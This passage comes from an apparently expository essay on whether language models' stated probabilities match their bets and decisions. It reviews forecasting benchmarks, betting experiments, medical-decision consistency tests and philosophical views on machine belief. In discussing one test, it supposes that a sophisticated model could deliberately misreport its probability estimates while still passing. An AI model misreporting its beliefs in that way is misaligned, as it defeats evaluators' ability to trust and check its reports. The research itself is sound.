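Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that the result depends on how traders bet. If traders follow Kelly's rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a trader with wealth w and belief p buys w(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) contracts at price q, or sells if this is negative. Purchases and sales balance exactly when q is the average belief, weighted by wealth. In the example, the price would be 0.44 if traders had equal wealth. Wolfers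 and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk and found that the price usually stays close to the average belief when opinions are not too widely spread.

Their traders are more realistic, since few people stake everything on a slight difference of opinion. But the price is still an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and that average can be wrong. If a model prices the Moon contract at 0.55 and an exchange prices it at 0.62, the gap doesn't measure the model's error. To find out which is more accurate, a researcher has to score both against outcomes over many contracts.

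### Models against markets and experts in late 2026

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated benchmark of forecasting questions, on which expert forecasters clearly beat the best model at the time. By July 2026, the organisation that runs the benchmark reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

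The comparison with superforecasters is indirect because they made their forecasts in 2024 and the newest models answered none of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with two-year-old forecasts. The institute lists this among its own caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

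Market prices have been harder to beat. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing significantly better, with Brier scores that beat the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 on the questions each had answered. The test puts forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because the prices they were shown were ten days older. Even so, three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

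ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without that price in the prompt. Converted back to difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, the typical results were about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 0.085, so a good score on such questions may come more from the price than from the model.

Metaculus hides its expert forecasts from the bots and has both groups answer the same questions during the same weeks. It picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares them with its ten professional forecasters on another, so luck on the first set doesn't help the bots in the comparison. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. For the latest round, *FutureEval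 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports −0.26, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the humans did, and −0.26 means 0.3 percent less. Humans still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest, in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. One developer also turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a profit depends on stakes and timing as well as on probabilities, and newspapers don't report the bettors who lost their money.

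Most of these leading systems combine several models with extensive searches, so their records don't show how well one model answering one prompt would do. In the spring Metaculus contest, the best bot built on the shared prompt came 18th of 173. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems. It also reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("B if A") than on ordinary ones, so a good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good conditional estimates.

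### Comparing models before anything settles

A researcher can measure how far two models disagree even without outcomes. Differences in log-odds are more useful than plain differences when probabilities are small. Prices of 0.62 and 0.55 differ by 0.29 in log-odds, while 0.04 and 0.01 differ by 1.42, although their plain difference is smaller.

She can also compare rank order, since two models can agree on which assertions are more likely even if one prices them all higher. She should compare the gap between models with the spread across wordings. If model A's price ranges from 0.50 to 0.70 across five equivalent prompts, a gap of 0.07 between it and model B is weak evidence that the models differ.

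Agreement between models is tempting evidence that they are right. Suppose k models make errors with the same standard deviation σ, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Correlation between models limits how much averaging their estimates can help, as it does with repeated replies from one session. If the correlation ρ is 0.8, five models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. Models trained on much of the same text can share a popular mistake, and asking more of them will not reveal it.

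The Metaculus results are consistent with models' forecasts not being independent. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the human team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear gain from adding bots after the second. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten, though the weaker bots must be much of the reason. Models that have seen the same market price are even less independent. Of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price.

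## Testing whether the estimate predicts what the model does

A model's estimates can score well against outcomes and still have little to do with its decisions. Suppose a model answers 0.62 to the plain question about the Moon. If that number guides its behaviour, then in a new session the model should buy a YES contract priced at 0.50 and decline one priced at 0.70.

The model should make the decision in a separate session, because if it can see its earlier estimate, it only has to compare two numbers. A mismatch between the estimate and the decision can still have several causes. The model may reach a different estimate the second time, especially since payoffs alone can shift its stated probability. It may keep the same estimate but mishandle the payoffs or avoid risk. Or it may decide on some other basis and have given a probability only because it was asked for one.

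### Bets on forecasting questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models on 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers obtained each estimate in two ways. In the first, they asked a plain question and the model gave a number after some analysis. In the second, the model replied with only T if it thought the event would happen or F if not, and the researchers used the token probability of T as the estimate.

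Next, each model bet on the same questions with an imaginary $100. The prompt quoted a market probability, 0.454 in the revenue example, and told the model to form its own estimate, compare the two and bet like an expert trader. The model had to place a bet. In one version its utility was linear, so every dollar counted the same and the best bet was the whole $100 on whichever side seemed underpriced. In the other its utility was logarithmic, so the best bet was the Kelly stake. With an estimate of 0.554, that stake is (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of the $100, or about $18.30 on YES.

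No model bet on the side implied by its own estimate more than 79 percent of the time, regardless of the utility or how the estimate was obtained. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half of the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the Kelly stake than a bet of zero.

#### What the market price could explain

Only the betting prompt mentioned a market price, so the two prompts gave the model different information. A sensible forecaster who learns that the market is at 0.50 might lower her estimate from 0.62 to 0.56. Her Kelly stake would then fall from 24 to 12 percent of her money, and the researchers would count the smaller bet as an inconsistency. But she would still bet on YES, because moving partway toward the price cannot take her estimate past it. Deference to the market can therefore explain bets of the wrong size more easily than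 bets on the wrong side. The exception is a model that adopts the price completely, because it has no reason to prefer either side but the prompt requires it to choose one.

The paper's main text and appendix describe the market differently. According to the main text, the prompt called the market fair and free of arbitrage. If the model took "fair" to mean that the price was the true probability, no bet could have a positive expected gain. But the prompts printed in the appendix call the market "inefficient" and warn that it "may not reflect the true odds", which gives the model a reason to trust its own estimate. The word "fair" is therefore not the explanation, unless the actual prompts differed from the printed ones.

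The betting prompt also told the model to make a fresh estimate, but the analysis used the earlier one, so some mismatches could come from ordinary variation between sessions. Suppose single answers to the Moon question vary around 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 24 percent of them would fall on the wrong side of a price of 0.55, compared with about 1 percent for a price of 0.40. A match rate of 79 percent could therefore be good or bad, depending on how close the estimates were to the prices. The bets themselves were fairly stable, though, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between the sides a model chose under the two utilities.

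Random variation also can't explain why the GPT models were wrong more than half of the time, since it would only bring the match rate down toward 50 percent. Something systematic must have pushed their bets the other way. They may have bet on the outcome they rated more likely, whatever the price. A model that puts an event at 0.30 when the market puts it at 0.20 should buy YES, but would buy NO if it bet this way. If a model's estimates are usually closer to 50 percent than the market's, betting this way produces more wrong bets than right ones. The older models in kosti's dice game behaved similarly.

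Pal and colleagues checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at market probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma chose a wrong side. (The prompt's worked example contained an error, giving a Kelly stake of $13.30 on NO where the formula gives $40.) But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check could not have revealed a tendency to bet on the more likely outcome. An urn with 30 red balls out of 100 and a price of 0.20 for red would have revealed it, because the correct bet there is on red even though red is less likely to be drawn.

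#### Defending an answer

The same paper also tested, without a market, whether models keep their answers when challenged. After a model answered a question, the researchers objected, for instance by telling it that the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept its answer. If a model's confidence guides its behaviour, it should keep confident answers more often than doubtful ones. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by the token probability the model gave to its answer being true, then computed the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the share rises from every band to the next.

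Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for the small Llama model. The GPT models' confidence therefore predicted one kind of decision well and another poorly. Their trouble with the market may have come more from betting than from the estimates.

The paper also reports that better calibrated models bet against their token-probability estimates more often, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlations across seven models were −0.46 and −0.25, and with so few models a correlation must be about 0.79 in size to be statistically significant.

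### Two conditions for a stated probability

A bet is easy to interpret only if the model's choices follow the payoffs in the prompt. The tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) don't assume this. (The payoff experiment by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues is a separate study.) The tests need only a stated probability, a decision from another session and the actual outcome for each of many cases. They allow the model to have any preferences about the results and to choose partly at random.

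The first condition is that the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated. In separate sessions, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The illness rate is 50 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second, so the model evidently used information that its stated probability doesn't contain. A forecast based on the probability alone has a Brier score of 0.21, and one that also uses the decision can score 0.183, which is 13 percent better.

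The second condition is that decisions move with the stated probability. When there are only two options, the model should choose "ill" at least as often for patients at 0.60 as for patients at 0.30. A third option, declining to diagnose, complicates matters, because a sensible model might decline most often in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number d between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when she is not. If qₐ(p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a, the sum

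Σₐ qₐ(p)dₐ

must not fall as p rises.

Suppose that at low probabilities, the model rules out the disease in 90 percent of cases and declines in 10 percent. At middle probabilities, it rules out the disease in 30 percent, declines in 60 percent and diagnoses it in 10 percent. At high probabilities, it declines in 30 percent and diagnoses the disease in 70 percent. Set d to 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for declining and 1 for diagnosing. Multiplying each action's share of cases by its d and adding the results gives 0.05, 0.40 and 0.85 for the three groups. The model passes because these sums increase, even though it declines most often at middle probabilities. The researchers don't know the model's preferences, so they use a computer to find the values of d that make the smallest increase between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If even the best values leave a decrease somewhere, the model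 fails.

The paper proves that a roughly rational agent who really holds the stated probabilities could have produced the data if and only if the data satisfy both conditions. Passing does not prove that a model reports its estimates honestly, because a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport them and still pass.

Interpreting a failed test also requires assuming that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. A model might diagnose older patients more readily because it treats a missed diagnosis as worse for them. If older patients are also ill more often than the stated probabilities imply, the test would indicate missing information even though the model's values explained its decisions. The researchers accept this risk because preferences that could change with every patient could justify any decision.

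#### Four medical tasks

The model had to estimate the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, and diagnose each one. The researchers used real patient data for heart disease and diabetes, and probability models built by a pediatric specialist for the other two. They sampled 200 cases per task and repeated the prompts five times. In a plain question, they described the patient and asked for the probability. In the decision prompt, which contained no payoffs, they asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to.

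All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, so the decisions always contained some information that the stated probability did not. To measure how much, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the outcome from the stated probability, with and without the decision. The table's first column of figures shows the average reduction in squared error from adding the decision. The last two columns show results for a second version of the plain question, which included a statement that the answer would be scored with a Brier-type rule.

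| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Typical change with scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Adding the decision reduced the error by 10 to 22 percent for heart disease, depending on the model, but by an average of only 2 percent for fever. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help, as the example of the 100 patients would suggest, since the stated number there was already calibrated.

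Variation between sessions could account for part of this failure. A model whose estimate for a patient is around 0.62 may write 0.52 in one session and 0.72 in another. If its decision is based on 0.62, the decision adds information missing from either written number and improves the prediction, because it is a second measurement of the same estimate. Averaging the five answers before running the test would show how much of the failure remains.

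The second condition held more often. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability, and in 6 more the results were compatible with a weak relationship. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

Announcing the scoring rule had no visible effect on the estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the better models. Two independent answers to the same prompt typically differ by √2 times their standard deviation, which is 0.13 to 0.16 for these models, and their estimates changed by less than that after the announcement. Llama's estimates changed by 0.218, well above the 0.136 expected from chance.

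The same study tested coherence by comparing a model's overall probability for a patient with the weighted average of the probabilities it gave for each possible value of one additional fact. No model was consistently best. Good results on the decision tests did not correlate with good results on the coherence test, so a model can act on its stated probabilities even when they break the laws of probability.

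### One belief behind sixteen answers

One way to handle noise is to treat every answer as an imperfect measurement of the same underlying estimate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether she had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged one of the players. The third was the survey-experiment forecasting task described earlier.

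For every case, the researchers collected 16 outputs with separate prompts, each of which told the model to reason first. Three were judgements of probability, namely a number, a choice among five ranges and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was an ordinary decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The other 12 were decisions with an explicit threshold, presented in three ways:

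| Threshold | As an instruction | As a bet | As a cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Act if the probability is at least 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | A miss costs 19 times a false alarm |
| 10% | At least 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times |
| 20% | At least 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times |
| 33.3% | At least 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | Twice |

The threshold is the same across each row, so a model that minimizes its expected loss should make the same decision throughout. Any difference must come from the presentation or from noise.

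#### The statistical model

The analysis gives each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies around z. For a decision, the chance of acting, P, follows

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)),

where α and β are estimated separately for each decision prompt and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes acting more likely. The model acts half of the time when ln(z/(1 − z)) = −α/β. For example, with α = 2.2 and β = 2, this happens at z = 0.25, and at z = 0.40 the model acts 80 percent of the time. If the prompt had set a threshold of 20 percent, the model would effectively be demanding 25.

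The researchers estimated these curves on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgements. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between 0.80 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

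The researchers also fitted the curves to two of the three presentations and predicted the third, and did the same with the three areas. For the best models, accuracy stayed high even when both the presentation and the area were new. This is better evidence for a common estimate than accuracy on familiar prompts, where the fitted curves could have matched each prompt's peculiarities.

The result most relevant to elicitation is that, for the best models, asking fifteen more questions added little to the single stated probability. The researchers predicted each of the other 15 outputs twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the remaining outputs, and compared how far each prediction exceeded chance, which is a concordance of 0.50. If the full set gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 percent. The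 actual ratio was above 90 percent for the best models, but for weak models the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other outputs.

Concordance only measures order, though. A model that refused every bet until its belief was twice the correct threshold could still be perfectly predictable. The researchers also dropped every case in which any of the 16 replies was unreadable. This had little effect for most models, but it removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, which may make that model look more orderly than it is.

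#### A higher bar for bets

The fitted curves show where each model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models plotted, switched close to the thresholds in the prompts, however they were presented. The weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, switched further from the thresholds, and where they switched depended on the presentation. They often switched at a higher probability when the threshold was presented as a bet than when it was presented as an equivalent instruction or penalty for errors.

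A series of BUY or PASS offers would make such a model's probability estimate look lower than it is, as it would with a cautious trader. The paper notes that the higher bar isn't necessarily irrational, since caution about risk could justify it. A plain question avoids the problem.

#### How much depends on the reasoning text

The researchers measured how much a model's estimate depends on the reasoning it writes. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, without telling them to give a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, for 25 answers per case. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half appeared even when the reasoning was identical.

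A larger version of the test collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another better than chance, so the model doesn't form its estimate entirely anew in each session.

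A test that collects estimates and decisions in separate sessions will therefore find some mismatch even if every decision follows from the estimate reached in its own session. Both models in this experiment were much weaker than the strongest available, and the share could be different for stronger models.

The researchers also applied the first condition of Yamin and colleagues to the hidden belief instead of a single stated number. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the outcome beyond the hidden belief, and the average violation was below 5 percent of the rate at which the outcome occurred. This fits the idea that noise in single answers explains part of the earlier failures. But the researchers had inferred the hidden belief from all 16 outputs, including the decision under test, which makes the condition easier to satisfy.

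### Tasks with a known probability

None of these studies can show whether a bad decision came from a bad estimate or from a failure to act on a good one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by using tasks with known true probabilities.

Each prompt contained a table of earlier cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model had to estimate the probability of a positive outcome for a new case, or decide whether to label it positive. The probability prompt also explained a quadratic scoring rule and stated that honesty would maximize the model's expected score. The decision prompt gave the penalty for each kind of mistake. The two penalties always summed to 10, and nine pairs gave thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers used the two prompts in separate sessions.

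Suppose the true probability is 0.62, a wrong positive label costs 7 and a wrong negative label costs 3, so the threshold is 0.7. The expected cost is 0.38 × 7 = 2.66 for a positive label and 0.62 × 3 = 1.86 for a negative one, so the model should choose negative. Now suppose it states a probability of 0.75, which would justify a positive label. Acting on that estimate would cost 0.80 more than the best decision, and Sun and colleagues call this the belief loss. They call the rest of the model's excess cost the optimization residual:

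total loss = belief loss + optimization residual.

If the model labels the case positive, its total loss is 0.80 and the residual is zero. If it labels the case negative, its total loss is zero and the residual is −0.80, because the decision was better than the stated probability implied. If it correctly states 0.62 but still labels the case positive, the residual is the full 0.80.

#### Losses and switch points

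The table gives average losses for cases with five features. The researchers divide each loss by the largest loss a mistake could cause, so that all thresholds count equally. The last column is the share of cases in which the nine decisions had a single switch point.

| Model | Reasoning | Total loss | Belief loss | Residual | Single switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 100% |
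| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 | 98.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | On | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 44.5% |

Turning reasoning off barely changed GPT-5.5's belief loss but made its residual about four times as large. GPT-5.4 Mini's residual was 0.043 without reasoning and zero with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception and did about as well without reasoning. On easier tables with at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of the Gemini models made no errors when they reasoned.

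For cases with a single switch point, Sun and colleagues also compared that point with the stated probability. The two agreed closely for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini with reasoning, and less well for Llama 4 and Qwen. The comparison favours the weaker models because it leaves out their cases without a single switch point, which were more than half of Qwen's. The thresholds are also 0.1 apart, so the comparison can't detect small disagreements.

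Some of the belief loss may not be a mistake. The true probability in these tables depends only on how many features a case has, but the prompt doesn't mention this rule. A model that looks only at earlier cases with exactly the same features will get a different answer. When the researchers used that answer as the correct one, GPT-5.5's total loss with medium reasoning fell by 0.021, to about zero. GPT-5.5 had apparently used the narrower comparison both to state probabilities and to make decisions.

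#### Giving the model its own estimate

The residual could come from bad arithmetic with the costs, or from the model using a different estimate when it decides. To find out which, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in three conditions and counted how often its decision matched its stated probability:

| Condition | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and decision in separate sessions | 87.0% | 98.4% |
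| Decision after the probability, in one conversation | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Stated probability supplied, table removed | 87.7% | 100% |

When the model could reason, the few mismatches disappeared once it was given its earlier estimate, so it had probably made a different estimate in the second session. Without reasoning, supplying the estimate hardly helped. The model apparently had trouble turning a probability and two costs into a decision, although it might instead have ignored the estimate. In either case, a bet from a model that isn't allowed to reason can misrepresent a good estimate.

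#### Training one without the other

Sun and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B to improve either its stated probabilities or its decisions. One task was to decide whether to issue a hail warning for Denver. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced the belief loss by 0.125. Total loss fell by only 0.024 when the model made its decisions in separate sessions, but by 0.111 when it stated its probability first in the same conversation. Rewarding good decisions reduced the belief loss by only 0.020 but total loss in separate sessions by 0.184. Most of that gain disappeared if the model had to state a probability first.

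In this model, the stated probability and the decision can improve almost independently, and writing the number down changes how the model decides. A prompt that asks for a probability and a trade in the same reply would hide this independence. Even if the two matched closely, that would not show that the model relies on the number for decisions when nobody asks for it.

### Why the results differ

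The later results differ from the 79 percent ceiling partly because the studies used different models. The betting study used models from 2024 and 2025. In the later studies, the strongest models from 2026 usually acted in line with their stated probabilities, and the weaker models did not. Reasoning also matters, as the two versions of GPT-5.5 show. But nobody has repeated the Metaculus bets with the newer models, so we can't fully separate the effect of better models from that of easier tests.

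The later tests were probably easier in one respect, because their prompts included the evidence, such as a patient's profile or a table of data, so both sessions started from the same facts. The Metaculus prompts gave only the question and, in the betting prompt, the price. Each session had to recall and weigh its own considerations, which leaves more room for the estimates to differ. The Moon assertion also comes without evidence, so giving both prompts the same short summary of the state of lunar missions would make them more comparable.

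The measures also set different standards. Suppose a model buys a contract only when its estimate is at least 0.10 above the price. Its purchases would rise smoothly with its stated probability, so it would do very well on concordance and satisfy the second condition of Yamin and colleagues. Yet Pal and colleagues, who force a bet and count the side, could find it on the wrong side whenever its estimate was above the price by less than 0.10. Someone predicting which contracts the model will buy can correct for this constant margin, but someone who reads a probability straight off the switch point will get a figure that is 0.10 too low.

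A test of the Moon estimate should predict how often the model will buy at several prices. If its answers to the plain question average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and it bases each decision on a fresh estimate of the same kind, it should buy in about 99 percent of sessions at a price of 0.40, 76 percent at 0.55, 21 percent at 0.70 and 1 percent at 0.85. If it instead buys in 76 percent of sessions at 0.40 and 21 percent at 0.55, that would suggest it buys only when the price is at least 0.15 below its estimate, most likely out of caution or as a way of bargaining. If purchases hardly change with the price, the model is not basing its decisions on the probability it states.

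Quoting the same price in half of the plain questions would show whether the price itself changes the estimate. Adding a contract on the urn with 30 red balls would show whether a model simply bets on the more likely outcome. If it does, its decisions about the Moon are not evidence against its estimate.

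## Whether the estimate is the model's own belief

If a model prices the Moon contract at 0.62, buys below that price and declines to buy above it, the number describes its behaviour well. But a model could behave this way without having any view about the Moon, for instance by predicting what a sensible trader would do. Whether 0.62 is the model's belief depends on where the number comes from and on what counts as a belief.

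### Where the number could come from

| Explanation of the price | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model's own degree of belief | Plain answers, NO prices and purchases all point to about 0.62, and relevant news moves them together. |
| A guess at what a human trader would say | A remark that traders are too excited about space raises the price but not the plain answer. |
| A recalled market price | The price matches an old exchange price and hardly moves when the prompt adds later news or a new deadline. |
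| A trained manner of answering | The model gives about 0.62 to many unrelated assertions about ambitious projects. |
| A number made up for this prompt | Prices scatter widely across fresh sessions and predict nothing else the model does. |

Adding news to the prompt is a particularly useful check. Suppose the news is that a crewed lander has failed a test, and the model, asked in a separate session, judges this failure half as likely if the Moon walk will happen as if it won't. Its odds on the Moon walk should then halve from 1.63 to 0.82, which lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.45. A model that merely repeats an old market price would stay at 0.62, but one that guesses what traders would say might also move to 0.45, since traders read the news too.

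The explanations can overlap. A person who sees a market price of 0.62 and trusts it may come to believe 0.62. Although the number came from a market, the belief is her own if she uses it in her decisions and revises it when she learns more.

### Whether talk of confidence is literal

Researchers often write that a model is 70 percent confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that they generally mean this literally. The phrase can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because those concern the next word, while the researchers are talking about confidence in a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The researchers also mean more than that the number is useful. Those who want to build honest models distinguish between a model that reports its own confidence and one that imitates a well-calibrated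 person, and this distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report.

Theories of belief differ on what would make it literally true that a model has a particular degree of belief. Behaviourists treat a degree of belief as a number that summarizes consistent choices, so they could read a belief of 0.62 directly off a stable switch point. Mentalists treat it as a real state that helps cause the choices, so for them the switch point is only evidence of a belief. Keeling and Street think the researchers are mentalists, because the researchers hope to learn how a model works inside.

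Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief. Beliefs might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment described in text, but so might statistical patterns in language. They also doubt that current methods would measure degrees of belief if models have them. A single written number is a random draw, and the spread of repeated replies depends on the user's sampling settings. Sampling at temperature 1 from all possible tokens avoids that distortion, but nobody has explained why the resulting distribution should reflect a degree of belief.

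Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they apply to words rather than assertions. In the earlier example, "Yes" had a token probability of 0.72 and "No" had 0.08. Suppose "Probably" had 0.12. Ignoring it gives an estimate of 0.90, while counting it as seven-tenths of a "Yes" gives (0.72 + 0.084)/0.92 = 0.87. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a word's probability with the confidence the word expresses.

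The objection about random draws is the easiest to answer, because averaging many replies reduces the noise. The missing explanation is a more serious problem, because even a thousand replies would only measure the distribution of replies more precisely. The experiment with sixteen answers per case partly fills this gap. If a strong model made up each reply separately, one hidden number would be unlikely to predict so many answers. But the experiment doesn't show what produces that number inside the model.

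### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what such an inner state would have to be like. They look for it in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and propose four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, covers combinations such as "A and B", and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
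- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent. But meeting only one standard is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a method that other researchers had developed, using accuracy alone, to read truth from activations. It had been right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks the truth.

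The standards were not written for prices, but they can be adapted. Earlier sections covered tests of accuracy, coherence and use. Uniformity matters most for the Moon assertion because nobody can yet check the answer, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from accuracy tests. The case for trusting a price of 0.62 therefore depends on how the prompt performs on other subjects. If it gives sensible prices for known facts, dice and settled forecasts, we have a reason to interpret the Moon price in the same way, but the Moon price has little support if the prompt works only for dice.

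### Belief as the best prediction of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this view requires neither consciousness nor any specific internal counterpart of a belief.

One version of the view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses his idea of a "real pattern", which exists in data that can be described more briefly than by listing all of it. Suppose a researcher records a model's 1,000 decisions to buy or pass, from 50 sessions at each of 20 prices. If an estimate of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10 predict nearly all of the decisions, two numbers can replace a list of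 1,000. An interpretationist could count this as evidence of a belief, especially if the same numbers also predict the model's plain answers and its advice to someone planning a lunar business.

The strongest models do well by this standard. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its predictive results and still deny that the models believe anything. Two descriptions of a model's beliefs can also predict the same trades. "The model puts the Moon walk at 0.62" and "the model thinks traders put it at 0.62 and copies them" predict different trades only when the model's own estimate differs from the traders', so the researcher has to look for such cases.

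#### Role-play

Sceptics can say that the pattern comes from the model playing a character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the name "simulators framework" for an influential early account in which a model can play a wide range of characters. On one reading, these characters are short-lived products of role-play, and there is no individual behind them to hold a belief.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a chatbot's output as make-believe that can still inform people, as an instrument can. The price a model gives could then be useful even if nobody believes it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. On their view, a model that writes "0.62" hasn't stated a probability, though a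 researcher could still use the figure if it correlates with outcomes.

An estimate given in role-play could still be the model's own belief. An actor who improvises a scene as a doctor has to draw on what he knows about medicine. Similarly, a model that plays a competent trader needs some estimate of the chance of a Moon walk, which may be the same one that produces its plain answer.

#### Believing and accepting

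In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the further possibility that a model accepts a claim without believing it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept her client's innocence during a trial, whatever she believes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance can change with what is at stake.

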